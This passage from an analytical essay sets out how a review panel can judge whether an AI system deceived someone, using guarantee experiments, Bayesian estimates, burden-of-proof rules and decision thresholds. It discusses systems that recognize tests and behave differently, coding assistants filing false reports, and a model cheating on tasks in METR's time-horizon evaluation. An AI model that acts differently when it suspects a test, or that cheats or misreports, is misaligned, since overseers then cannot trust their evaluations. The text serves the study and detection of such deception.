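An agent may have more than one reason for what it does. Suppose headquarters also gives a weak S 1.5 points for defending. If T is certain not to attack, defending earns S 3.5 points and retreating earns 3, so S still defends, and the experiment seems to show that it wasn't trying to avoid an attack. But if S were also certain to get the 1.5 points whatever it did, retreating would earn 4.5 and S would retreat, so avoiding an attack was one of its reasons for defending.

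Ward and colleagues' definition covers this case, because it allows an agent to intend several outcomes jointly even if none would be a sufficient reason alone. They acknowledge that checking every combination is infeasible in practice. The panel should at least guarantee each benefit the auditor has identified separately, and then all of them together. A real preference for defending would still show up in these tests, because nobody can give S the experience of defending while it retreats.

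The guarantee may also change more than it should. In the explosives example, the user's added sentence may have alerted GPT-4 to what the text was. But Ward and colleagues also consider the possibility that GPT-4 knew this from the start, and that the explicit mention of C-4 changed its goals by making it give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful.

A control can help detect such effects. Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 to make a user say "banana", and it dropped hints about yellow fruit. The hints stopped when the user's message already mentioned a banana, but continued when it mentioned an apple instead. GPT-4's behaviour therefore depended on the particular word rather than on any mention of fruit. Situation D in the registration record has the same purpose.

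A harder problem is that S may recognize the experiment. If S wants to avoid attack and realizes that retreating will count against it, it has a reason to keep defending. It will also keep defending if it doesn't believe the guarantee. In both cases, it would look like an S with a harmless taste for defending.

For this reason, a retreat is stronger evidence than continued defence. Suppose the panel initially thinks that the two models are equally likely, and that an S trying to avoid attack has a 40% chance of recognizing the experiment and defending throughout. If S defends, the probability that it was trying to avoid attack falls from 50% to 0.4/(0.4 + 1), or about 29%, which is far from proof that it wasn't. Running another 200 games would hardly help, because an S that recognized the experiment once would probably do so every time.

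Investigators can make the system less likely to recognize the test by inserting the guarantee into a preserved conversation and changing as little else as possible. They can also search ordinary records for cases where the guarantee arose naturally. For example, some users of a coding assistant will have said they would accept the code whatever the report contained. If false reports are much rarer in those conversations than in similar ones without the guarantee, the panel has evidence of purpose from situations that nobody designed as a test. Such users may differ from others in other ways, so this evidence should only supplement the experiment.

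### Three possible rulings

Because the panel may be left with several admissible models, it needs three possible rulings on each count.

- *Convict* if every admissible model finds deception, or if the evidence makes the ones that don't sufficiently improbable.
- *Acquit* if every admissible model finds no deception, or if the evidence makes the ones that do sufficiently improbable.
- *Unresolved* in all other cases.

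The sample registration record allows only "yes" or "no", so a panel that wants the option of "unresolved" should have it registered beforehand. For example, the record could specify that retreating in at least 150 of the 200 games in situation C supports conviction, retreating in 50 or fewer supports acquittal, and anything in between leaves the charge unresolved.

The panel can still give an informative ruling when a disagreement remains. If the disagreement is about a fact, the panel can say how likely each side is to be right and what evidence would settle it. If it is about a concept, such as which background possibilities to hold fixed, a probability would make little sense, but the panel can give a conditional ruling, such as "the operator deceived T if it could have installed the honest setting, and otherwise did not".

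### The burden of proof

Someone has to bear the consequences when a charge of deception is unresolved. In a lawsuit or a public accusation, the accuser should bear them, because a finding of deception can do serious damage and the accuser chose to bring the charge. Before a product launch, the developer should bear them, because it is asking other people to accept the risk. An unresolved charge would then lead to no penalty in court, but could be a good reason to postpone a release.

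Even where the accuser bears the overall burden of proof, the side that holds the relevant information should have to produce it. For example, a developer that claims S never observed its type should have to supply the logs.

The burden of proof also affects which models the parties will propose. A developer in court benefits if the charge stays unresolved, so it has a reason to keep proposing new models. A rival has the same incentive in a review before release. The panel should admit a late model only if its sponsor shows that it fits the evidence already collected and explains what further evidence would count against it.

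### How sure the panel should be

How much evidence the panel should require depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let *p* be the probability that S deceived T, *A* the cost of convicting S wrongly and *B* the cost of clearing it wrongly. If the panel had to do one or the other, convicting would have the lower expected cost when

$$p > \frac{A}{A+B}.$$

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. An old legal maxim holds that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If we take this to mean that a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%. When the decision is whether to delay a release, missing deception may be the worse mistake. If releasing a deceptive system would be four times as bad as delaying an honest one, the threshold for delay is 20%.

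Suppose the panel's final estimate is the 29% from the experiment. That is far too low to justify a public finding of deception, but high enough to justify delaying the release. These decisions do not contradict each other, because they are based on the same estimate and differ only in how serious a mistake would be.

The costs are hard to measure, and a party could choose them strategically, just as it could choose variables. The panel should therefore set separate thresholds for each use of the ruling before it sees the results. It should also set a threshold for acquittal. If it publicly clears a system only when the probability of deception is below 10%, a probability of 29% leaves the charge unresolved.

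The panel must base *p* on evidence about S, not on the share of models that imply deception. In the war game, one model in 12 implied deception, but that doesn't mean there was an 8% chance that S deceived T.

### Reporting every reading

Whatever it decides, the panel should publish the verdict under every causal model it could not rule out. METR took a similar approach in June 2026 when it estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon is the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR published three figures, depending on how it scored attempts in which the system had cheated.

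An evaluator could count a successful cheat as a success, count it as a failure or leave it out, and reporting a single figure would have hidden that choice. Which scoring rule someone prefers may depend on whether they want to know what the model can achieve by any means or how much honest work it can do.

A panel should list the eliminated models of the war game separately, with the reason for rejecting each. Publishing the verdicts of all 12 models with equal prominence would bring back the 11–1 vote. For a charge still unresolved after the experiment, the main finding could be as short as this: "S deceived T if, when weak, it would rather have retreated, but did not purposefully deceive T if it would rather have defended. S kept defending when we guaranteed that T would not attack, but it may have recognized the test."
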